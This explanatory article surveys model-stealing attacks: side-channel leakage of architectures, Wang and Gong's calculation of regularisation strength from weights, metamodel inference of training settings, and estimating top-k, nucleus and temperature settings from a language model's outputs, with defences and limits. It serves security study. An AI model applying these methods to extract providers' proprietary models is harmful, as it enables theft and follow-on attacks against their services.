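# Stealing the hyperparameters and architectures of machine learning models through side channels and observation

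## What a model's owner keeps secret and how it can leak

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Companies often let customers send inputs to a model over the internet and receive answers for a small fee, while the model itself stays on the company's computers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) defines model stealing, also called model extraction, as an attack on a model's confidentiality that may aim to roughly copy its behaviour or to learn about its architecture, training settings or weights. Some research on model stealing concerns only the design, meaning the shape of the model and the settings its makers chose.

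### A small image classifier

*Training a Classifier*, a beginners' tutorial for the widely used machine learning library PyTorch, builds a model small enough to examine piece by piece. The model sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, including frog, ship and truck. Each photograph passes through five layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the set it receives. The first two layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters over the picture and compute how well each spot matches each filter. After each of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 square. The other three layers are fully connected, which means every output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. The last layer produces ten scores, one for each class, and the model picks the class with the highest score.

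| Layer | Shape | Weights | Multiplications per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 6 filters of 5 × 5, over 3 colour channels | 456 | 352,800 |
| Second convolutional | 16 filters of 5 × 5, over 6 channels | 2,416 | 240,000 |
| First fully connected | 400 inputs, 120 outputs | 48,120 | 48,000 |
| Second fully connected | 120 inputs, 84 outputs | 10,164 | 10,080 |
| Third fully connected | 84 inputs, 10 outputs | 850 | 840 |

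The architecture consists of the network's layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learns in training, 62,006 of them in this case. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error, using four photographs at a time. Someone had to choose that batch size of four, the learning rate of 0.001, which scales each adjustment, the momentum of 0.9, which carries part of one adjustment over into the next, and the two passes through the training photographs. The trained model is right on 54% of 10,000 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference.

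Now suppose a company put this classifier behind a paid service. Amazon runs such a service, Rekognition, and its *DetectLabels* documentation page lists what a customer gets back. For a picture of a lighthouse, the response includes the label "lighthouse" with a confidence of 98.4629, plus extras such as related categories and the model's version number. It doesn't include the model's layers, weights or training settings. Even a customer who supplies the training data may not learn the settings. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes a training mode at Amazon and Microsoft in which the service searches for good settings itself and doesn't disclose them.

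A hyperparameter is any setting that the designer chooses, rather than a weight that the model learns. Some hyperparameters fix the architecture, like the number of layers or the size of the filters. Others govern training, like the learning rate and the batch size.

The third kind governs the sampling of outputs, and the image classifier has none of it, because it simply picks the top score. A language model does something looser. For every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) it computes a raw score, the logit; it then turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. One sampling setting is the temperature *T*, which divides the logits *z* before the conversion:

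p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Lowering a language model's temperature makes it more likely to choose the highest-scoring token. With two tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Another setting, *k* in top-k sampling, limits the model to choosing among the *k* highest-scoring tokens. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) treats these settings as secrets in their own right and estimates both from the text a model returns.

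Whether sampling settings such as temperature and top-k are secret depends on the service. Users can set the temperature themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. With Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, the user's temperature and top-k values have no effect, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, so the provider chooses them.

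Owners guard all this mainly for financial and security reasons. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, put the cost of training a model on the scale of GPT-4 at over $100 million, and they count carefully designing the network and tuning its settings among the owner's expenses. A thief who gets only the design saves only that part of the cost, though Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the thief could also use a novel architecture for a quite different task. On security, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls model extraction "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", since many ways of fooling a model work better for an attacker who knows its internal details.

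### Stealing a design, stealing weights, imitating behaviour

People use "model stealing" for thefts that have little in common. Oliynyk and colleagues sort them by whether the attacker wants exact properties of the victim model (the model under attack) or an approximation of its behaviour.

The small classifier's design consists of only the shapes of five layers and a few training settings. Someone who steals it still needs photographs, labels and computing time to train the network. Stealing the weights means getting 62,006 numbers, and the thief normally has to know the architecture first, because a weight is useless to someone who doesn't know where in the network it belongs. An imitator can do without both the design and the weights by sending the classifier many photographs, recording its answers and training another model to give the same ones.

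The attacker's substitute model need not have the same architecture as the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack on a malware detector in which a pretrained image network imitated the victim more closely than a network of the victim's own type did. They suspect that the pretraining made up for the attacker's small data set.

Researchers judge the theft of a property, such as a filter size of 5 by 5, by comparing the stolen value with the true one. They usually judge an imitation by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the victim model agree. A copy can reach high fidelity even if its maker doesn't know how many layers the victim has.

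Papers use different terms for these attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes "functionality stealing" from "architecture stealing", while *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes "functionality extraction" from "component extraction", which covers both weights and architecture. A headline about "model extraction" could refer to any of these.

Even in principle, an attacker who can only query a model cannot always recover its exact weights. Querying works well for very simple models. With logistic regression, which is little more than one weighted sum, an attacker can set up equations from the answers and solve them, using one to four queries per weight by the count of Oliynyk and colleagues. For neural networks, NIST cites a result that exact extraction is impossible. One reason is that different arrangements of the same weights can give identical answers. In the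 classifier, swapping two of the 120 units in the first fully connected layer, together with all their weights, leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them. It remains possible to extract a network that computes the same function. Unlike the order of the units, their number affects how much work the computer has to do.

### Why the architecture leaks

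The last column of the table gives the number of multiplications in each layer, which depends only on the layer's type and size. Doubling the filters in the first layer from 6 to 12 would raise the total from 651,720 multiplications to 1,244,520, and the model would normally take longer to answer on the same machine with the same software. Anyone able to time the computation would therefore learn something about the architecture.

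They would not have learned much from the total time, since many architectures could produce the same one. But layers differ in memory use as well as arithmetic. The first convolutional layer reuses its 456 weights for more than half of all the multiplications. The first fully connected layer fetches about a hundred times as many weights from memory and uses each of them once. The layers run one after the other, so their order and sizes affect when the computer is busy, which memory it touches and how much current it draws.

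Each of these can serve as a side channel, an unintended signal of a computation. NIST's definition covers both a program's non-functional characteristics, such as running time and memory use, and physical effects of the hardware, such as power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. A trace is a recording of such a signal over time while the victim model runs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the main sources. Running time can vary with the type of layer. The processor's cache, a small fast memory that programs share, holds signs of what the victim used recently. Power consumption can reveal where one layer ends and the next begins, and circuits give off radio-frequency emissions as they switch, which a nearby probe can pick up.

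Training settings such as the learning rate do not leak this way, because they don't change the amount of work inference takes. If the classifier's designer had chosen a learning rate of 0.01, the weights would be different, but inference would still take 651,720 multiplications. An attacker who wants the training settings has to look for them in the weights or in the model's answers. The values of the weights also mostly leave the amount of work unchanged, except in programs that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. But they slightly affect power use and radiation, and with enough careful measurement an attacker can sometimes work out the weights from those effects.

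Size also affects what can leak. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that side-channel research grew up around cryptographic keys, which are short and fixed in length, whereas a network may have billions of weights. An architecture is much closer to a key in size. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who works on these attacks at Binghamton University, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that most practical applications use some version of a known model, so recovering the architecture often comes down to recognising it. An attacker can therefore list possible architectures, called a candidate set, run each one and see which trace looks most like the victim's. Rakin concludes that side channels have revealed architectures "across the board", but that none can recover weights reliably at the scale of large language models.

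Real traces are noisier than the arithmetic alone would imply, because compilers rearrange operations, number formats vary within one model, and the hardware does its own scheduling. An attack that works on one machine may therefore need to be reworked for another.

### Four levels of access

An attacker with the least access has an ordinary account and can only send queries. The attacker must then infer everything from the model's answers: labels, confidence scores and, for some language models, log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens). Google Cloud returns log probabilities on request. Prices and rate limits restrict the number of queries, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call this limit the query budget in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*.

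A co-located attacker has more access, through a program running on the same physical machine as the victim model. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) assumes this program has only an ordinary user's rights and might pose as a browser extension. It shares the processor's cache with the victim and can watch while other people use the model. It never has to query the model, so the owner sees no unusual pattern of queries. Public clouds routinely run strangers' programs on the same hardware, and *DeepTheft* (2023) considers such attacks better suited to clouds than attacks that require physical proximity to the server.

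A much stronger assumption is that the attacker controls the operating system, as a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder who has taken over the whole machine would. Such an attacker can usually read the model directly from memory, without side channels. If the model is inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system, the attacker cannot read it but still controls when the program inside runs and stops. That control allows far finer timing than an ordinary program could manage.

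The fourth level is physical proximity, where the attacker brings instruments to the device. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) reports that measurements on two kinds of small processor revealed the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) and the weights. Besides the measurements, the attack needed only some known inputs or outputs.

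This order suits a server in a guarded building, but it is nearly reversed for a smart camera or a drone, which anyone can buy and open on a workbench. The kind of signal also doesn't determine the level of access an attacker needs. For example, *DeepTheft* uses a power side channel without physical access to the machine.

Attackers with more access can usually steal more, but this is only a rough pattern. Oliynyk and colleagues find that software cache and timing attacks reveal only the architecture, while hardware attacks sometimes reveal the weights as well. Rowhammer, in which a program disturbs memory cells and infers what they hold, is hard to classify this way. Researchers have used it to extract information about the weights of fairly complex image networks. Oliynyk and colleagues list it under hardware access, but by NIST's definition it requires only an unprivileged program on the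 victim's machine.

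## Computing the regularisation strength from a trained model

An attacker who has a model's training data and its trained weights can calculate the regularisation strength, written λ (lambda). Timing and power use don't reveal training settings such as this one. Wang and Gong (2018) showed how to calculate it in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, which gave hyperparameter stealing its name.

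### What λ does and why it costs money

Training usually means searching for the weights *w* that make some objective as small as possible. In many methods the objective has two parts:

objective(w) = loss(w) + λ R(w)

The loss measures how badly the model fits its training examples. The regularisation term, R(w), measures how big the weights are. An L2 penalty adds up their squares, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Without a penalty, a model with many weights can fit the noise in its training data and then do badly on new data. A large λ keeps the weights small but makes the model fit the training data less closely. When λ is close to zero, the weights depend almost entirely on the training data.

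The best λ depends on the data, so people mostly find it by trial. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the training data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They do this for every candidate value of λ and keep the one with the best average score. Seven candidates take 35 training runs, plus a final run on all the data with the chosen value. Nearly all the computation goes into choosing λ, so somebody who can get it from elsewhere needs only the final run.

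### One equation per weight

At a minimum the objective has zero slope, which means that a tiny change to any one weight makes no difference to first order. Write b_i for the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th weight, and a_i for the slope of the regularisation term. Then, for every weight,

b_i + λ a_i = 0

An attacker who knows the weights, the training data and the algorithm can compute every a_i and b_i, which leaves λ as the only unknown. A network the size of the small image classifier, if its makers had trained it with such a penalty, would supply 62,006 equations for this one number. At an exact minimum a single equation would do. In practice training stops slightly short of the minimum and the equations disagree a little, so Wang and Gong use least squares, which picks the λ that makes the squared left-hand sides add up to as little as possible:

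λ̂ = − (Σ a_i b_i) / (Σ a_i²)

The hat marks an estimate. The simplest case is ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs and uses squared errors with an L2 penalty. If the matrix X holds one training example per column and y holds the targets, then after cancelling a factor of 2

a = w and b = X(Xᵀw − y)

Take a model with one weight and two training examples: input 1 with target 2, and input 2 with target 3. The objective is

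(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λw²

Setting its slope to zero gives 5w − 8 + λw = 0, so w = 8/(5 + λ). With λ = 1 the trained weight is 8/6, or about 1.333. The attacker solves the same equation for λ instead:

λ = (8 − 5w)/w = (8 − 6.667)/1.333 = 1

Now suppose the owner publishes the weight rounded to 1.3. The attacker then estimates λ as (8 − 6.5)/1.3, which is about 1.15. A 2.5% error in the weight has caused a 15% error in the estimate of λ.

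Wang and Gong prove a general version of this. If the weights are an exact minimum, the estimate of λ is exact. If they are slightly off, the error in λ is roughly proportional to how far off they are. In the example, λ̂ falls by about 4.5 for each unit that w rises near the true value, so rounding w down by 0.033 raises the estimate by 0.15. For larger deviations, the error is no longer proportional. When Wang and Gong shifted one weight of a ridge model trained on a diabetes data set, the error grew linearly at first and then quadratically.

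### Other penalties and other models

The same procedure works for other learning methods, but some have objective functions with corners, where the slope is undefined. LASSO, for example, is linear regression with an L1 penalty. The slope of |w| is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, so a_i is the weight's sign. The corner is at zero, and L1 penalties drive many weights to exactly zero. Wang and Gong exclude those weights, which leaves fewer equations, but a single non-zero weight is enough to compute λ. The attack fails only when λ is so large that every weight is zero and the model is useless.

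For support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, the corner is in the loss. Their usual loss, the hinge loss, is zero for examples safely on the correct side and rises in a straight line for the rest. The attacker leaves any training example that sits exactly on the corner out of the calculation.

Kernel methods fit curved relationships by comparing each new input with all the training examples. They have one coefficient per training example, so the attacker takes slopes with respect to these coefficients and gets one equation per example. For kernel ridge regression, the equations reduce to λα + Kα − y = 0, where K is the table of similarities between training examples and α is the coefficients. Some methods have more than one λ. Elastic net, for instance, uses an L1 and an L2 penalty, each with its own strength, and least squares finds both strengths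 at once.

Wang and Gong also studied a three-layer neural network (input, one hidden layer, output) with an L2 penalty. They used only the equations for the output layer's weights. To compute these, the attacker runs the training examples through the network and multiplies each hidden unit's activation by the errors at the output.

### How accurate it was

Wang and Gong tested the attack on six public data sets of 100 to 45,210 examples. They trained models on a laptop, using known values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000, and compared each estimate with the true value. For the regression methods, the relative error stayed below 0.01%. The estimates were most accurate for ridge regression, because a formula gives its exact minimum, while most other methods approach theirs iteratively and stop close to it.

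They report the neural-network errors in a graph without giving the numbers, and conclude that the attack is accurate for every method they tried, including these networks. I would not rely much on this result for deep networks, since theirs had a single hidden layer.

The attack also worked when the weights were secret. Wang and Gong first recovered them from the model's outputs by solving equations, then computed λ from the stolen weights. The estimates remained accurate on the two data sets for which they show results.

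### Getting the tuning cheaply

Wang and Gong consider an attacker who is a customer of a training service like Amazon's, where the secret search for good settings is expensive but training with a λ that the customer supplies is cheap. The attacker pays for the search on a small sample of the data, computes λ from the resulting model, and then pays for one training run on all the data with that λ. They call this "Train-Steal-Retrain".

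In simulations, the method greatly reduced computing time. For ridge regression on a data set of nearly 20,000 examples, half of them used for training, a 3% sample was enough to match the error of the full procedure almost exactly, about eight times faster. For a support vector machine on the largest data set, called Bank, a 1% sample was enough, and the method was about 15 times faster. The speed-up grows with the size of the data because the search time rises faster than the number of examples.

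They then tested the attack on Amazon Machine Learning, using logistic regression on the Bank data. Amazon disclosed neither the weights nor the regularisation strength λ, so they first stole the weights with 200 queries at $0.0001 each.

| Method | Data for choosing λ | Data for the final model | Total cost | Relative difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | All | All | $1.02 | Baseline |
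| Small sample only | 15% | 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Train-Steal-Retrain | 3% | All | $0.16 | 0.92% |

Stealing λ cut the bill by 84%. Training on less data saved about as much but harmed the model more, because a small sample gives a fairly good estimate of λ but a poor estimate of the weights.

The stakes in this test were low. The bill was a dollar, and the λ came from SigOpt, a separate tuning service that worked with Amazon's platform, so the experiment didn't extract a secret of Amazon's own. The strategy is also worthwhile only if a small sample gives a good λ but is too small to train a good model, and the customer can't do the search themselves.

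### Rounding the weights

Since the error in λ grows with the error in the weights, an obvious defence is to round the weights before releasing them. Rounding to one decimal place changed the test performance of every method Wang and Gong tested by no more than 2%. The amount of protection depends on the penalty and the loss.

Rounding the weights protects LASSO very little. Even with one decimal place, the attack's relative error stayed below about 10⁻³ on all the regression data sets. Rounding protects models with L2 penalties better because the least-squares formula divides by Σ a_i², which for an L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is often small, so a small rounding error causes a large error in λ. With an L1 penalty, each a_i is 1 or −1, so the formula divides by the number of non-zero weights, which is usually larger.

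On the diabetes data, rounding to one decimal multiplied the attack's error by 10¹¹ for ridge regression and by 10² for LASSO. The ridge factor overstates how much rounding protects the model, because the estimate was almost perfect before rounding. An error of 10⁻¹³ multiplied by 10¹¹ is still only 1%. With a single weight, rounding causes similar errors for both methods. If the earlier example had used LASSO and ended with the same weight of 1.333, λ would have been 2.67, and rounding the weight to 1.3 would have changed the estimate to 3. The error would have been 12.5%, compared with 15% for ridge.

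The effect of rounding also depends on the loss function. On the Madelon data set, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error by 10⁵ for logistic regression and by 10⁶ for a support vector machine with a squared hinge loss, but by only 10² for one with the ordinary hinge loss.

An attacker may not need an accurate λ. Retraining the two-example model with λ = 1.15 gives a weight of 1.30, where the correct λ gives 1.33. Wang and Gong also found that an inaccurate λ was good enough on the Bank data. When the weights were rounded to one decimal, a customer who sampled 10% of the data still came within about 0.1% of the full service's accuracy, six times faster. Rounding therefore reduced the savings but did not eliminate them. They suggested adding noise to the objective as another defence but did not test it.

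### Who knows the data and the algorithm

A customer who uploads data to a training service knows the data, and the services Wang and Gong studied publish their algorithms. Attacking someone else's commercial model is much harder. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the attack needs full access to the model, so an attacker who can only send queries must first steal the architecture and weights. Even then, the attacker would lack the training data needed to compute the slope of the loss.

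Keeping the algorithm secret also defeats the attack. Wang and Gong suspect that in some cases no attack could succeed without knowledge of the algorithm, because logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine with another might produce the same weights.

### When training never reaches a minimum

The zero-slope assumption is the one I find hardest to accept for large networks, whose training is often stopped early. If the two-example model starts at w = 0 and trains by gradient descent, with each step moving w downhill by 0.01 times the slope, w reaches 0.96 after ten steps. If training stops there, the attacker's formula gives λ ≈ 3.3, when the true value is 1. The attacker can't tell whether the weight is small because of the penalty or because it hadn't finished growing.

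The slope of the loss doesn't always shrink as real networks train. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured it during training, over the full training set for image models and over 100,000 examples for language models. With well-suited training algorithms, the slope shrank on CIFAR-10, a small image task, and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew on the large ImageNet collection, although the models were still improving. A remaining slope doesn't by itself prevent the regularisation strength from being computed, since the penalty's slope cancels it at a regularised minimum. However, a growing slope suggests that training hasn't settled at a minimum.

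Language-model developers may not want the slope to vanish. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) finds that constant or nearly constant slopes seem to help training, and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that slopes tend to increase with most training algorithms. Part of this may be noise, because developers usually monitor the slope on one small batch of examples at a time. An attacker with all the data could average that noise away.

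Averaging doesn't help with normalisation layers, which most modern networks contain. These layers rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size, so doubling all the weights just before one doesn't change the network's output. The loss therefore has no slope in the direction that makes those weights longer or shorter, which is the only direction in which an L2 penalty pulls, so the slopes of the loss and the penalty can't cancel. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove that such a network, trained with an L2 penalty, has no point of zero slope unless those weights are zero. Over those weights, Σ a_i b_i is zero, so the attack's formula returns λ̂ = 0 whatever the true λ was.

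*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) notes that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, obey this scaling rule only approximately. The last layer of a network also often has no normalisation after it, so using only the output weights, as Wang and Gong do, would avoid this problem. This approach would still require training to have reached a minimum.

Large networks also tend to apply λ differently, as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. This is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, but not under AdamW, a training algorithm popular for language models. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if AdamW converges when using the full data set at every step, it meets the conditions for a minimum of the loss alone, subject to no weight being larger than 1/λ in size. An attacker would then learn only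 that λ is at most 1 divided by the size of the largest weight. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) concludes that weight decay in modern networks is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps by changing the course of training.

So λ may have a different measurable effect on a large network. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows that in layers followed by normalisation, the ratio of gradient size to weight size settles near √(2λ/γ), where γ is the learning rate. For one ImageNet run with λ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.045. Somebody who measured the ratio would learn λ/γ but not λ, because λ = 0.001 and γ = 1 give the same value. The measured ratio also lags behind the formula when the learning rate falls towards zero at the end of training, as it often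 does. Defazio wanted to fix a training problem and does not discuss theft.

### Later work

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) uses a condition related to the zero-slope condition to recover training examples, rather than the regularisation strength, from the weights of networks trained with weight decay. This suggests that at least some small networks get close enough to a minimum for such equations to be informative.

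Few have followed Wang and Gong in stealing training settings. In 2023 Oliynyk and colleagues listed only one other attack of this kind, which guesses settings such as the batch size from a model's outputs. *(A)iSpy*, by Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), describes a more recent attack that uses malicious code inside the victim's training software to read the settings, including weight decay, and hide them in the model, instead of solving equations. They estimate that finding good settings for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, takes up to 20 days of computing on graphics processors.

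## Guessing training and sampling settings from a model's answers

Calculating the regularisation strength requires the victim's weights and training data. An attacker who can only send queries has to guess settings from the answers. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) showed how to do this with a metamodel, a classifier that takes another classifier's answers as input. The attacker trains thousands of networks with known settings, sends them all the same queries, and trains the metamodel to predict each network's settings from its answers. The attacker then sends those queries to the victim model and feeds its answers to the metamodel.

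### Ten thousand digit classifiers

Oh and colleagues needed networks that were quick to train, so they used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Every network had a few convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. The number of layers, the training algorithm and other settings varied, with 18,144 possible combinations. They trained 10,000 networks at about five minutes each, which took 40 days of graphics-processor time. They discarded networks that were less than 98% accurate and added ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, for a total of 11,282 models. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and used 1,000 others as targets of the attack.

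The attack, called kennen (German for "to know"), has three versions. The simplest, kennen-o, sends the victim model 100 ordinary pictures of digits. The victim returns ten probabilities for each picture, and the metamodel uses these 1,000 numbers to predict 12 settings at once.

The kennen-i version designs its own query by starting from a picture of a digit and adjusting the pixels until the attacker's own networks classify it differently depending on one setting. For example, networks with max pooling tend to classify one such picture as "1", and networks without it as "0". That single query detected max pooling with 94.8% accuracy. The attacker needs to see inside only their own networks to design the picture, but each picture reveals just one setting, and a digit classifier's ten possible outputs can distinguish at most ten options for that setting.

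The most accurate version, kennen-io, designs 100 pictures and trains a metamodel to interpret the answers, alternating between the two tasks.

| Setting | Options | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 4 types | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | Yes, no | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Max pooling | Yes, no | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
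| Filter size | 3, 5 | 50.0% | 84.6% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Number of weights | 8 sizes | 12.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Ensemble | Yes, no | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.2% |
| Training algorithm (optimiser) | SGD, ADAM, RMSprop | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
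| Amount of training data | All, half, quarter | 33.3% | 73.8% | 84.8% |
| Which portion of the data | 7 portions | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Average | | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

The metamodel's accuracy varies a lot between settings. It almost always detects max pooling, but it gets the batch size wrong nearly half the time. Its wrong guesses tend to be close to the true value, such as three layers instead of two.

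Oh and colleagues don't fully explain why the attack works. When they plotted the answers, networks with dropout formed clusters, as did networks trained with RMSprop. Most of the information seems to lie in the less likely digits, because good classifiers nearly always give the same top digit. When the victim returned only its top digit for each ordinary picture, the attack's average accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely above chance. It was 54.4% with only the least likely digit and 69.7% with a full ranking of the digits.

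An owner could therefore block most of kennen-o by returning only the top label. This works less well against kennen-i, which uses designed pictures and averaged 52.7% with top labels alone and one query per setting. But these pictures don't look like normal digits, so an owner who monitors queries might notice them.

### Victims unlike the attacker's networks

In the main test, the victims came from the same population as the attacker's networks. Oh and colleagues also tried victims outside that population, and measured how much of the metamodel's advantage over chance survived:

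(accuracy on unfamiliar victims − chance) / (accuracy on familiar victims − chance)

Kennen-io kept 81% of its advantage when it was trained only on networks with two or three layers of each kind and the victims had four of each. It kept 70% when the victims used both a training algorithm and a batch size that were missing from the attacker's networks. These figures exclude the settings that were deliberately different, since the metamodel had no examples of the right answer for them.

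Differences in training data reduce accuracy more. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a metamodel on networks that classify cartoons. It predicted about 80% of the settings correctly for a victim trained on the same cartoons, but only about 40%, close to chance, for victims trained on photographs or sketches of the same kinds of object. A victim's probabilities depend on both its settings and its data, and training only on cartoon classifiers did not require the metamodel to separate the two effects.

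They tried to fix this by training networks on several styles of picture. Part of their system converts each network's answers into features, and they train it until other networks can't predict from the features which style the answers came from. The metamodel then predicts the settings from those features. The attacker needs to know only which classes the victim distinguishes, and can collect pictures of them independently.

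The improvement was modest. DREAM averaged between 49% and 52% accuracy on photographs, cartoons and sketches, compared with 43% to 48% for a version of kennen-o and 40% for chance. On four collections of handwritten digits, it averaged between 48% and 57%. Its accuracy for batch size never exceeded 48%, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy this low provides weak evidence about any one victim, and a commercial model's training data is usually secret.

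### Only the settings on the list

A metamodel's main limit is that it can predict only settings in its candidate set. If the candidate batch sizes are 64, 128 and 256, it would predict one of these for a victim trained with a batch size of 32. Oh and colleagues trained every network with a learning rate of 0.1, so their metamodel could not be trained to predict learning rates.

Adding five more learning rates would multiply the number of combinations by six, although the attacker needs to train only a sample of them. The time needed to train each network is a bigger problem. If each took a day instead of five minutes, training 10,000 of them would take 27 years on a single processor.

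For larger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues downloaded 19 networks already trained on ImageNet photographs, from five families of architecture, instead of training their own. Each trial tested the metamodel on victim networks it had not been trained on. It identified the right family 90.4% of the time after 100 queries and 94.8% after 1,000, compared with 20% by chance. This attack is far more practical, but it reveals only the family, not the number of layers or anything about how the network was trained.

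An attacker who uses sabotage doesn't need a candidate set. Rahaman and colleagues used the planted code of (A)iSpy to obtain the learning rate, optimiser and batch size without error for 19 combinations of model and data set.

### Counting tokens to find top-k

A language model's sampling settings are easier to infer than its training settings, because they act directly on the output. Choosing sampling settings can also be expensive. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh and colleagues give the example of a company that compares nine configurations by having 20 people each assess 100 paragraphs per configuration. At $3.50 per assessment, this costs $63,000.

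An attacker can find *k* in top-k sampling by sending the same prompt many times and counting the different next words. Suppose a prompt has five possible next words, with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. A service with *k* = 3 drops the last two and scales up the others to 50%, 31.25% and 18.75%. An attacker who sends the prompt 20 times will probably see exactly three different words, as the chance of missing the third is 0.8125²⁰, about 1.6%. If the service had dropped nothing, the chance of seeing neither of the two least likely words would be 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%.

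The attacker then has to rule out nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*. With *p* = 0.75, the service would also keep three words in this example, since the first two add up to only 65%. A second prompt can distinguish the two methods. If it makes ten words equally likely, top-k sampling still produces three of them, but nucleus sampling produces eight.

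Values of *k* used in practice are larger and need more queries, mainly because the rarest permitted token may take many queries to appear. In tests on GPT-2, Naseh and colleagues used 700 queries for *k* = 30 and 8,000 for *k* = 100. With a temperature of 0.8, which makes rare tokens rarer, they used 1,500 and 20,000.

### Finding the temperature and the nucleus threshold

To estimate the temperature, the attacker needs the probabilities of two tokens before and after the service applies its sampling settings. Call them p₁ and p₂ before, and q₁ and q₂ after. Then

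T = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

For the earlier pair of tokens with logits of 2 and 1, the original probabilities are 73% and 27%. If repeated queries return them 88% and 12% of the time, the formula gives a temperature of ln(73/27) / ln(88/12), or about 0.5. The formula still works if the service also uses top-k or nucleus sampling and keeps both tokens, because these methods scale up both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

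That factor gives an estimate of the nucleus threshold, *p*. In the five-word example, the most likely word went from 40% to 50%, so the estimate is 40/50, or 0.8. The true threshold was 0.75, but any value above 0.65 and up to 0.8 would keep the same three words. Real models have tens of thousands of tokens, so the range of thresholds that would keep the same tokens is usually narrower.

Naseh and colleagues used about 10,000 queries to GPT-2 to estimate temperatures to within about 0.01 on average. Their estimates of *p* were similarly close, except when the service combined nucleus and top-k sampling, where they estimated *k* as 35 when it was 40 and *p* as 0.83 when it was 0.80. They also simulated 100 services with random settings and correctly identified the combination of methods in every one. The most complicated case took about 400,000 short queries, which would have cost between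 $0.80 and $40 on the GPT-3 models of the time. They tested the attacks only on systems they had set up themselves, not on commercial products.

These methods estimate *k*, *p* and temperature without a list of candidate values, but they still assume that the service uses one of a set of known sampling methods. If it uses a different one, the estimate could be precise but meaningless.

### Getting the original probabilities

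Counting tokens requires no knowledge of the model, but the temperature formula needs the original probabilities, which some services supply. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's service and vLLM, a program for running language models, typically return log probabilities calculated before the temperature is applied. If a service instead returned probabilities calculated after the temperature was applied, they would match the observed frequencies and the formula would always give 1.

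An attacker without log probabilities can use a public copy of the same model to estimate the temperature from finished text, without repeating any prompt. Mikhaylovskiy (2026) describes a way to do this in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*. The method looks for the temperature at which the model's expected total logit matches the total for the tokens in the text. For example, if two possible tokens have logits of 2 and 1, and the text uses the first 88% of the time, the average logit is 1.88, which is the average expected at a temperature of 0.5.

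Estimating the temperature this way worked for most models when the same model generated and assessed the text, and fairly well within some families of related models. For some pairs of unrelated models, the estimate had almost no relation to the true temperature. The method also failed at very low temperatures, where different settings produce identical text.

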